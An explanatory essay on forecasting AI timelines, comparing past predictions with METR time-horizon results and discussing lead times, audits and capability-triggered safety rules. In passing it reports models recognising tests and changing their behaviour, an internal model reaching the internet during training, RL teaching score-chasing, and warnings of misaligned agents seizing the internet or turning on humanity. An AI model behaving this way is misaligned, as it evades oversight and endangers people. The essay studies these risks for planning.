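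Recent evidence is the main argument for a narrower distribution. Cotra wrote in November that a naive reading of METR's findings at Anthropic implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the findings changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress than happened. That is a reason to give less weight to the experts who underestimated progress the most.

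Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster trusts two experts equally. One expects fast progress and gives powerful AI a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The other expects slow progress and gives it 10%, so the average is 35%. Before METR reported a speed-up, the fast-progress expert had given one like it a 4% chance and the slow-progress expert had given it 1%. If the speed-up is real, the forecaster should shift the weights to 80% for the first expert and 20% for the second, because the first thought it four times as likely. The weighted average then rises to 50%. If the forecaster thinks there is only an even chance that METR is right, and would learn nothing if it is wrong, the average rises to about 43%.

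Even the fast expert was badly surprised in this example, as Kokotajlo was in reality. An event that surprises everyone is also evidence that all of their models are missing something, which is a reason to be less certain about what comes next. Ord's median of 2038 predates METR's findings and now looks too late, but the findings weaken his argument for a wide range less. A forecaster has good reason to move a lot of probability into 2027 and 2028, but less reason to cut the chance of a much later date to almost nothing, because METR's findings don't show whether gains on tests carry over to badly defined research or whether governments and companies will slow AI development.

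New data won't necessarily narrow the range either. When a reader asked whether another year of results should reduce the uncertainty about Automated Coder, an author at the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but could easily increase it. If AI arrives on schedule or sooner, forecasters will grow more confident. If it seems to be late, they will have to spread the remaining probability over more years, when compute and staff will be growing more slowly.

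## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some forecasts have already come due, and they give a rough idea of how far to trust these methods. METR's trend line of March 2025 is the easiest to check. It started from a time horizon of about one hour and doubled every seven months. After 20 months, in November 2026, the line gives

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours

METR's figure for the best public models that month was 27 hours, nearly four times as long, which means one doubling every 4.2 months. With a doubling every seven months, AI would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months later than it did.

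Kwa and colleagues had also mentioned a faster pace, a doubling every three to five months, which gives a range of 16 to 102 hours that includes the result. Extrapolating from the short recent record would have been more accurate than extrapolating from all six years, but it was risky because the recent record had only six data points.

The tasks changed in the meantime, so this is an imperfect test. The first change made little difference to the long-run trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. The suite behind the 27-hour figure differs more, because it adds open-ended work as well as longer tasks. For the seven-month line to have been right, that suite would have to overstate horizons almost fourfold. The line was probably too slow, but nobody can say exactly by how much.

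The line also didn't cover work that a program can't score. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, meaning that it would succeed half the time at software tasks of that length. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40 hours. She had extended the long-run trend and raised the result somewhat because growth might have sped up. Within weeks she thought the forecast was much too low, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very noisy, but the model had solved 14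 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

Judging by METR's November figure of 27 hours, her first forecast was good and her correction went too far. That figure is just above her original median, and at the current pace it would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year. This comparison makes the correction look a bit worse than it should, because the new tasks are harder than the old ones and the companies' strongest models are not public. Still, she had raised her forecast fourfold largely because of one model.

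Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect a jump. Month-long projects usually break down into shorter pieces, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any size. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR's measurements haven't shown such a jump so far.

Ryan Greenblatt forecast that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a factor of 1.7. But at the low end of METR's range, where the overall speed-up is 1.3, AI's 80% share would be a factor of only 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. He probably underestimated the speed-up, but this is much less certain than an error in forecasting a benchmark score.

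Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, was also surprised. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that AI was better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks the result also rules out the strongest claims he had seen economists endorse about a shortage of computing power for experiments holding research back. Milder versions could still be true, because the shortage could start to matter later.

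An older forecast of Cotra's missed for a different reason. Her 2020 model estimated when transformative AI would become affordable by comparing AI training with the computation done by the human brain. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but assumed that better methods would raise efficiency by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

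Cotra took her 30% mostly from one paper's measurement of how quickly methods had improved on an image-recognition problem. This was the wrong trend to extend, because by 2020 the problem was easy and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while progress on the hardest problems was much faster.

### What 421 people predicted for 2025

An AI Digest survey offers a fairer sample, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the survey's 421 participants. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

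| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
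| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of benchmark scores. OpenAI's o3 model made the task easier, because it appeared while the survey was open and had already raised some of the starting levels, including SWE-bench Verified to 72%. On Cybench, where the median forecast was least accurate, some participants had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

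Revenue forecasts that extended the trend were still too low. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Answering 50% to all three questions would have scored very slightly better than the median forecasts on the usual squared-error measure.

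People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about things other than next year's test scores. Ege Erdil, for example, expects benchmark scores to keep rising but still puts full automation decades away, because he thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

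In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. It also lists three misses. American restrictions on selling chips to China came in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had expected them in mid-2024. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. The flood of AI-written propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

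Two of the missed forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and one predicted an effect on society that did not appear. The judge had volunteered on Kokotajlo's next scenario, which is a reason to discount the praise, but anyone can easily check the misses because the predictions had dates attached.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to greatly speed up AI research. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and both countries neglect safety to stay ahead. Machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. The AI could turn on humanity as early as 2030 if its goals are wrong. If they are right, a few technology executives and officials end up with most of the power.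 Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the scenario as a fast case at the 80th percentile, meaning that a slower course was about four times as likely as a faster one.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the first months of its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table adds later results where there are any.

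| Item | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by then |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | About $68 billion, at Anthropic's third-quarter rate |
| Leader's advantage over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
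| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | Roughly 2.5 to 7 hours in November |
| AI's speed-up of software research | 1.9 by the end of 2026 | Far behind in early 2026, about five months ahead in November |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace nearer 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, counted from April 2025, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75% it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

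The descriptive predictions did better. AI agents were impressive, unreliable and expensive in 2025, much as the scenario predicted, and coding agents became popular while personal assistants struggled to find users. The authors acknowledged one possible miss. After a Gemini model told a user to die in 2024, they expected no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of that behaviour, so it's unclear whether the incident counts. The authors also graded their own predictions, and a phrase like "beginning to transform their professions" is vague enough that it would be hard to prove wrong.

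METR's measurements of time horizons rose at 0.66 times the pace of the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error, and they rose at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the original graph showed four hours by the end of the year. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes.

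The corrected curve then climbed much faster than AI did. It reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The 27-hour horizon is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still four to eleven times shorter than that, it is at least 17 times below the curve, which puts AI well over a year behind at the current doubling time.

AI's help with research fell well short of the scenario's prediction. A critic at Second Thoughts noted that, by AI Futures Project's own estimate, it was at 17% of the prediction in early 2026. The critic argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected things with little direct bearing on real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centres. AI Futures Project replied that the 17% is arguably too harsh, because the scenario came out before METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and so its starting estimate was too high. AI helped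 about as much in late 2025 as the scenario had assumed it was already helping at the start of that year.

By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up in research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their figure of 1.7 is for overall progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, while the scenario's 1.9 is for methods alone. If methods supply half of progress, they must improve 2.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall. All of this depends on METR's estimate being about right. It is also hard to reconcile with the measured time horizons, because in the scenario AI reliably does weeks of work before research speeds up this much. Either AI can speed up research without that ability, or one of the two measurements is badly wrong.

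### How the forecasters' medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept a record of their own median dates for AGI, by which they mean roughly Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
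| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early figures are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 figure is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040 or earlier, and his 2030 figure, from November 2020, was for a "point of no return". Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction in 2026 and moved their forecasts earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project. In November, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

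The Metaculus community's median forecast moved from about 2070 to about 2033, a shift similar to Lifland's, though we can't tell from these two figures alone whether it ever moved later in between.

Some of the shift towards later dates can be explained without any bad news. Someone who gives AGI a constant 14% chance of arriving each year always has a median about 4.6 years away, so their median date moves a year later with each year that passes. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in both December 2022 and November 2025. A critic could fairly have said that his AGI was always the same distance off, but he also had specific reasons for the change, including an argument from Lifland and a colleague about how large the gap would be between strong benchmark scores and real automation.

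Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. This is harder to excuse, because a forecaster who uses the evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. In the AI Futures Project's record, he explains that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to the subject were biased towards them. A year later he admitted that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

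Zvi makes the same complaint about the November revisions. He thinks people were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly how fast they were moving. Lifland had just spent most of 2025 moving his date later, partly because he had corrected his own model, so the companies' statements would have had to outweigh his reasons for doing so.

### Predictions that were too fast, and the size of the sample

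Several of these forecasts expected too much too soon. SWE-bench scores fell short of the forecasts in both the survey and *AI 2027*, the predicted propaganda never appeared, and public concern about technology rose much less than the survey's participants expected. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. That date hasn't passed, but *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade away.

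The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every prediction it makes, whether or not the result is interesting. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. This 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were, but it counters the impression that informed people can be relied on to get AI right, or that they always underestimate it. Cotra, by contrast, revisited her January forecast because something had surprised her, and forecasts revisited for that reason will make forecasters look worse than they are.

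In these cases, extending trends worked a little better than unaided judgement, at least over a year or two. The worst survey forecast of a benchmark came partly from ignoring a trend, and Cotra's best forecast extended a trend with a small adjustment. When extensions failed, the forecaster had usually used data from too long a period or chosen the wrong quantity, as with METR's seven-month line and Cotra's 30%. Forecasters still have to judge which trend to extend, and that choice looks easier in hindsight than it was.

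The evidence here is weaker than the number of cases suggests. If the seven-month line, the revenue forecasts, Greenblatt's range and the AI Futures Project's August model were independent, all four would fall short by bad luck only one time in sixteen. But they could all have fallen short because AI progress sped up after 2024. If progress slows in 2027, forecasts made now could all be too fast.

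None of these cases tests a forecast of powerful AI itself, or even a trend extended over many doublings. A forecast that Ho and colleagues published in late 2025 will be a harder test. They extended the capability trend by three years and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

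## Why planners need both the capability and its timing

The projection by Ho and colleagues gives both a level of ability and a date. Planners need the level of ability to decide what to prepare for, and the date to work out which preparations can be ready by then.

A government might be planning for one of two kinds of AI. One is a coding assistant that makes programmers several times as productive but needs them to direct it. The other is an AI system that can do the work of the people who build AI, including deciding what to try next. Either could arrive in two years or in fifteen.

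| | In two years | In fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Support programmers who lose work, and press software makers to fix flaws before attackers use the same tools to find them | Change what schools and universities teach, and leave most of the rest to employers |
| AI researcher | Put outside inspectors into AI companies, protect the models from theft and draft emergency powers, using the experts and laws that exist now | Train inspectors, build up research on controlling AI, negotiate treaties and develop ways to check that countries keep them |

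A government that knew a major AI advance was two years away, but not what the AI would be able to do, couldn't choose between retraining programmers and drafting emergency powers. The date matters just as much. A new doctoral programme in AI safety is a good response if AI that can do a researcher's job is fifteen years away, but if it is two years away, the first graduates will finish about three years too late.

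The top row is already partly true. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies. The harder choices are in the bottom row, where forecasters' dates differ by decades.

### The lead-time rule

A measure's lead time, *L*, is how long it takes from the decision to its working in practice. Let *F*(*t*) be a forecaster's probability that the AI in question will arrive within *t* years. The measure is late if the AI arrives first, so

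chance of being late = F(L)

If a late measure is worthless, its expected value is its full value multiplied by 1 − *F*(*L*).

The table applies this rule to two forecasts. The faster is the invented forecast used earlier to explain medians, which gives even odds by the end of 2030. The slower is Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038.

| Measure | Lead time | Late on the faster forecast | Late on Ord's forecast |
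|---|---|---|---|
| Placing outside evaluators in an AI company | 3 months | About 3% | Well under 10% |
| Securing a company's models against theft by a foreign state | 2 years | 28% | Under 10% |
| A national law, from first draft to enforcement | 3 years | 40% | 10% |
| An influential book | 5 years | Over 50% | 20% |
| A new research field | 10 years | Over 60% | About 40% |

The lead times for security and the law are assumptions, but the others have some basis in experience. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to take in outside evaluators, and it had begun working with them by the end of November. Ord estimates that a book takes five years, including a year or more for it to have an effect. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

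Planners need a forecast for the specific capability that each measure is meant to deal with. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A two-year security programme could finish too late to protect against such an attack, even if powerful AI is ten years away.

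Planners can also use the rule to work out when they should have started. On the faster forecast, the chance of arrival reaches 10% at the end of 2027. A government that would accept only a 10% risk of being late with a three-year law should have begun at the end of 2024. Starting now still gives the law a 60% chance of being in time. Delaying the decision on a two-year measure by a year raises the chance of being late from 28% to 40%.

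A late measure can still be useful. A law that takes effect a year after the first AI able to work as a researcher appears can still govern the next model. But new encryption can't protect data that an attacker has already copied and can read once the old encryption is breakable. If an organisation needs three years to install new encryption and its records must stay secret for ten, it has to begin 13 years before anyone can break the old kind. Organisations with long-lived secrets may therefore already be late. Mowshowitz reports that in late 2026 the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

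### What can happen before an audit begins

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. At the beginning of December 2026, that start date was about 13 months away.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 12 times as long when the audits begin, growing from 27 hours to about two working months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will be about 3.6 times as long, or about two and a half working weeks.

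Auditors who prepare tests for today's models could therefore find that the models of 2028 pass nearly all of them. The same problem would recur with each yearly audit, because at the faster rate the horizon grows tenfold between audits. A legislature can reduce the problem by letting auditors change their tests without a new law, and by requiring companies to report large jumps in ability between audits.

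Amodei compares the meeting of AI and politics to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a full day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his conclusion that, since laws take time, companies should agree on standards while legislators work. But voluntary standards take time too. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace, claiming that an agreement to slow down would restrict product improvements. Governments may have to grant exemptions from competition law before companies can coordinate much.

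### Ord's advice for an uncertain date

In his advice for Forethought, Ord first warns against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider that outcome credible. The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events themselves, when only crude emergency responses will be possible.

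He recommends hedging towards early arrival, which means spending more on it than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. For example, a funder might have 100 units of money to divide between preparing for early arrival, which has a 20% chance, and late arrival, which has an 80% chance. Each doubling of the money spent preparing for the outcome that happens brings the same extra benefit. If no one adds money later, the best split is 20 to 80. But a late arrival leaves years for other people to contribute, and if they would add another 100 units in that case, the best split becomes 40 to 60.

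Ord thinks governments, universities and charities should hedge more than they do. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have made the opposite mistake by betting too heavily on powerful AI arriving early.

For that reason, Ord also wants them to keep some slow projects. When he began writing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, he worried that AGI might come too soon for the book to matter, and he later thought there was no time to write another. He now considers that argument weak, because a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes within five years would reduce a new book's expected value by only a fifth.

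By the same reasoning, a five-year project is the better choice on Ord's forecast if it is a quarter better than a one-year project, and a smaller advantage may be enough. On the faster forecast, it has to be nearly twice as good. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their next best, so a slow project can sometimes be the better choice even on the faster forecast. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. But he also says that direct work done today has extra value, because few people work on AI safety and governance now compared with the number who probably will later. This counts against slow projects and can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

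Ord's examples make slow projects look a little too good because all of them succeeded. He cites his book, Dafoe's field, and Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that more than 10,000 people have joined. A fair comparison would include slow projects that failed, such as books nobody read. His one-in-five figure also predates METR's findings at Anthropic. A writer who now sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years should expect a new book to lose half its value, which is a much stronger reason to write something shorter.

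The advice on late arrival is sounder. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the United States will have had at least one new president, the leading AI companies may be different, and China may have a strong chip industry of its own. Ord therefore advises people planning for that case to depend less on the details of today's politics, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever holds power now. A funder can pay some people to prepare for 2028 and others for 2040, so each can work towards a single deadline.

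### Acting on what people already know

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that discussions of timelines get far more attention than they deserve. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, so they should be working on solutions. She protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. She argues that a good plan should work across a wide range of dates, and that a plan that changes with every new model is too fragile.

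Elmore has also seen people mistakenly treat the median date as a deadline. They drop a promising project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. This overlooks the good the original project would do before its peak and the large chance that AI arrives after the median date. Her point supports Ord's case for slow projects, although she wants people to spend much less time on forecasts than he does.

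Small revisions to a forecast often shouldn't change a plan. If Ord moved his whole forecast two years later, the chance that a book taking five years to write would come out too late would fall from 20% to 10%, and the book's expected value would rise by only an eighth. Larger revisions can change a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast moved so far during 2026 that a planner relying on it might rule out most three-year projects.

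Elmore's argument also depends on a judgement about timing. "Too close" is a forecast, even without a date, and someone who expected dangerous AI in 2080 could agree with everything else she says and still see no need to pause now. People also dispute when a pause would be most useful. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares doing that research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Elmore could fairly reply that a campaign for a pause takes years to succeed, so campaigners had to begin before the ideal moment.

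Planners also need to persuade people who don't share their view of the danger. A minister with many other problems will ask why this one can't wait, and a forecast is one answer. Elmore worries that forecasts frighten newcomers and invite critics to argue over details instead of addressing the main point. Both can happen, and which matters more probably depends on the audience.

Some measures are worth taking on almost any timeline. Better computer security protects against today's criminals as well as future AI, and a system for reporting AI accidents is useful whenever accidents happen. The forecast still affects how much to spend on them and how fast. If a hospital expects only human attackers, it might sensibly replace its old software over ten years, but if it expects AI that can find every flaw, it might sensibly do so over one year.

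### Plans that wait for a capability

Planners can also avoid relying on a predicted date by tying action to a measured ability. Under such a rule, if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place. The safeguard isn't required until a model can do X, so the rule places little burden on developers if progress is slow.

AI companies already have plans of this kind. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Evaluators can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model helps. Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration in research likewise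 specifies a capability in advance.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide triggers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they suggest testing how well people can monitor the model. Infobae points out that the proposal includes no number, deadline, arbiter or role for government.

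On the same day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training an advanced model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and authorities could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
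- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or authorities could stop their training or use.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12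 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. Even the longer waits would delay progress by less than this if companies used the previous model to keep improving the next one during each wait.

### Choosing what to measure

A capability trigger needs a measurement that tracks the danger. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies measure it after pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers more often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record to encourage others to do the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*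 (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that the main difficulty is that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on loss and on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

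| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the speed of AI research.

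Computing power has a similar weakness. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that, according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold get stronger every year.

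### When the alarm comes too late

Even a well-chosen measurement takes time to make. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they had to update the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* before the end of the year. Between January and August, the best time horizon roughly tripled. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks from start to publication, and at the current pace the time horizon grows about 1.7-fold in that time.

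Companies can partly make up for this delay by acting before they have proof. In 2025 OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions. This approach brings safeguards in earlier than waiting for proof would, but it causes more false alarms. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a test that finds no danger is less reassuring.

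Models that a company uses only internally are harder to deal with. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back Mythos from general release between February and June 2026. Anyone who tested only generally available models would therefore have been about four months behind, or a little over one doubling. Amodei's proposals would cover internal use, an important improvement on rules that apply only at release. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have so far given evaluators less access than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a company determined to game a risk report would find it difficult.

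The response has a lead time as well. If AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of *D*, measuring it takes *M* months and the response takes *L* months, then the trigger has to be no higher than

D / 2^((M + L)/d)

where *d* is the doubling time. As an invented example, let the dangerous horizon be a working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Measurement and response together | Highest safe trigger, doubling every 3.6 months | Highest safe trigger, doubling every 7 months |
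|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,100 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 16 months | 92 hours | 410 hours |
| 39 months | 1 hour | 42 hours |

If a response takes three years and measurement takes three months, the trigger at the faster growth rate should have been one hour, which AI reached in March 2025. At the slower rate, the trigger would be 42 hours, which AI hasn't quite reached. So unless the response is very quick, a planner who wants to act on capability alone still needs to forecast how fast capability will grow.

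Some responses are quick. On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models connected to the internet during training because network filters had failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, Infobae reports. A government can respond faster if it passes a law, hires inspectors and sets up an appeals process in advance, based on a forecast, then uses its powers only when a model reaches the trigger. Amodei's principles would allow this if legislators passed them soon.

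Critics object that a trigger creates a false sense of safety when nobody can tell which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one by one could let companies continue dangerous development with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI until Congress passes full regulations. A pause would remove the need to judge each model, but legislators would still have to define superintelligence and decide when the pause could end.

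International competition also makes slowing down depend on having a large enough lead, which nobody has defined. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. A government that always wants a larger lead will never reach the point where its plan allows it to slow down.

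### The cost of preparing too early

A planner who prepares for much more powerful AI in 2028 may find that it arrives in 2040. Money will have gone to emergency measures that no one needed yet, and people will have given up long projects that they had time to finish. Forecasters who named the earlier date may also lose credibility, so people may be less likely to believe their next warning.

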